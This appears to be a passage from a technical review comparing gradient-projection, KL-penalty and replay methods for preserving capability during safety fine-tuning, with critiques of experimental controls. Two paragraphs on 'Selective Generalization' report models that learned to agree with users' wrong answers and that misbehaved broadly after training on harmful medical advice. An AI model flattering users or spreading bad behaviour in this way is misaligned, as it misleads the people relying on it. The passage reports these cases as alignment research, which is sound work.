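PCGrad may also have trained the models on capability questions, since its standard form trains on both tasks at each step. The paper describes using capability gradients from its 500 MMLU calibration questions for projection, but does not specify whether the update also included them. Mistral's MMLU score rose from 47.0% before training to 53.1% with PCGrad, and it also ended above 51% in the three PCGrad runs that trained only a quarter of the heads. Blocking safety steps that hurt capability could raise the score a little, because the steps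 that happen to help would remain, but training on MMLU questions is a simpler explanation.

Qwen's results with a random quarter of the heads are harder to explain, because PCGrad lowered GSM8K accuracy from 71.4% to 36.2%. Qwen's scores on this test vary widely between otherwise similar runs, which would make sense if training sometimes stops the model from writing out its working. The 88.2% in the full run may then mean that the model kept writing out its working, so it is weak evidence that PCGrad protected mathematical ability itself.

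If conflict explains why some heads are riskier to train than others, projection should narrow the capability gap between heads with low and high conflict scores. The gap shrank from 13.3 points to 1.6 in Mistral and from 5.3 to 2.8 in Llama, but stayed at 18.5 in Qwen. Cai and colleagues take this as evidence that the choice of heads matters separately from gradient geometry, which is reasonable for Qwen but less so for Mistral.

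### Conflicting preferences

*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces RACO, a method that handles opposing gradients without projection. RACO adapts CAGrad to preference data, with a separate DPO-style loss for each objective, such as helpfulness or harmlessness. It sums the objectives' gradients, weighted by the user's priorities, and adds a correction that favours whichever objective would improve least.

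The objective that improves least may be one the user cares little about, so RACO caps each objective's weight in the correction at the weight the user gave it. If the user's weights are 0.8 and 0.2 and CAGrad proposes 0.1 and 0.9, RACO uses 0.1 and 0.2. The second objective then counts twice as much as the first in the correction, instead of nine times as much.

RACO reportedly gives better trade-offs than other methods on summarization and safety tasks in three model families. Its convergence theorem guarantees that it approaches points where the gradient of the ordinary weighted loss is zero, which are also the target of plain training on that loss. The theorem therefore gives less support to the idea that weighted sums are the problem. Any advantage must come from which of these points the model approaches, or how quickly.

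### Controls for a projection experiment

A projection experiment needs a control that removes an equally large part of the safety gradient, but in an irrelevant direction. An ordinary random direction, like those in the test of GOAL, is unsuitable because it is nearly perpendicular to any gradient, so projecting it out should change almost nothing.

A matched control is easy to construct. Let $c$ be the cosine between the safety gradient and the reference gradient, and let $\hat g_{\text{safe}}$ be the safety gradient scaled to length 1. Draw a random direction $v$ of length 1 that is perpendicular to the safety gradient, and project against

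$$u = c\,\hat g_{\text{safe}} + \sqrt{1-c^2}\;v.$$

The matched control removes a direction that has the same cosine with the safety gradient as the reference gradient does. The remaining update therefore has the same length as after the real projection and, to first order, lowers the safety loss by the same amount. In the two-parameter example, a plain safety step raises the loss on task example a by 0.20. Real projection reduces the predicted rise to zero, while the matched control reduces it to 0.16 on average. If both recover the same amount of capability in a real model, removing the reference gradient's direction in particular was not important.

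Projecting conflicting gradients can make their sum longer. *NeuronGuard* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) projects only one of the two at each step, chosen at random, to avoid shrinking the update. Yet in the same example, the plain sum has length 2.2, compared with 2.8 after projecting only a's gradient and 3.2 after projecting both. Projection shortens a gradient, but it also stops the two from cancelling. Because Adam rescales each step, researchers should match the distance the parameters actually move. The rescaling can also turn a projected step back towards the direction that projection removed.

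The capability data need a control too. OGPSA's replay baseline used 10,000 general-data examples from UltraFeedback but none from HaluEval, which was the more useful reference set. A fairer test would train a baseline on the same 400 reference examples as OGPSA, with several mixing weights, and compare the models at equal safety. Sun and colleagues do show that OGPSA is faster than their version of replay. Supervised fine-tuning took 1 hour 49 minutes alone, 2 hours 56 minutes with OGPSA and 4 hours 5 minutes with replay.

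The remaining control is a KL penalty on the same reference prompts. It limits damage to capability without removing any direction from the gradient, so it tests whether projection adds anything beyond keeping the model's answers the same.

### A simpler penalty

*Selective Generalization*, by Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, makes this comparison for the reverse problem of protecting alignment while a model learns a task. It tests seven methods in two settings.

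In the first, they trained Qwen3-8B to give harmful medical advice, which also makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. They tried to keep the bad behaviour within medicine by using about 300 examples of good behaviour. Mixing these examples into the training data did not help, and giving them more weight improved general behaviour but weakened learning of the task. A KL penalty on the good examples and DPO on pairs of good and bad answers gave the best trade-offs, and both did better than projecting the task gradient.

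In the second, they trained Gemma-2b-it on maths problems in which users sometimes proposed an answer, and the proposed answer was always correct. The model became better at maths but also learned to agree with wrong answers. The protective data corrected users' mistakes about capital cities. Gradient projection gave the best balance, though the KL penalty also did well. The uncertainty over six training runs was large, so the ranking could easily change.

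The KL penalty may succeed because it pulls the model back after damage has occurred. Its gradient is zero at the start, when the model is identical to the original, and grows as the answers drift. Projection blocks predicted harm at the current step but doesn't repair earlier harm. It also ignores curvature. In the two-parameter example, projecting against a changes the safety gradient to (1.6, 0.8), which should leave a's loss unchanged. But if a's loss has a second derivative of 40 along the first parameter, the step still raises it by ½ × 40 × 0.16² = 0.51, about half the rise of 1.00 from the unprojected step.

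The penalty's advantage over mixing is more puzzling. A commenter on the post by Azarbal and colleagues pointed out that the two methods should act similarly if the model wrote the answers in the mix. But the good examples may have come from another source. Training on them would then also teach the model a new style, as other researchers found with safety data.

### Inferring where the cost lies

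If projection recovered capability at equal safety and the matched controls did not, some of the capability loss would have to come from directions that the safety and reference gradients share. That result would not identify the affected examples, because projecting against an average gradient leaves opposite effects on individual problems in place. The GSM8K result suggests that affected skills are also hard to identify, because protecting maths problems restored a score on factual questions.

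Failure is harder to interpret, but the loss on the reference examples can narrow down the cause. If that loss rises despite projection, the basis may be out of date, the steps may be too long, or the optimizer may have changed their direction. If the loss stays flat while the benchmark score falls, the reference examples don't represent what the model lost, or the score depends on something the loss doesn't capture, such as answer format. Recording the loss for each example before and after training would also show whether it rose on some examples while the average stayed stable.
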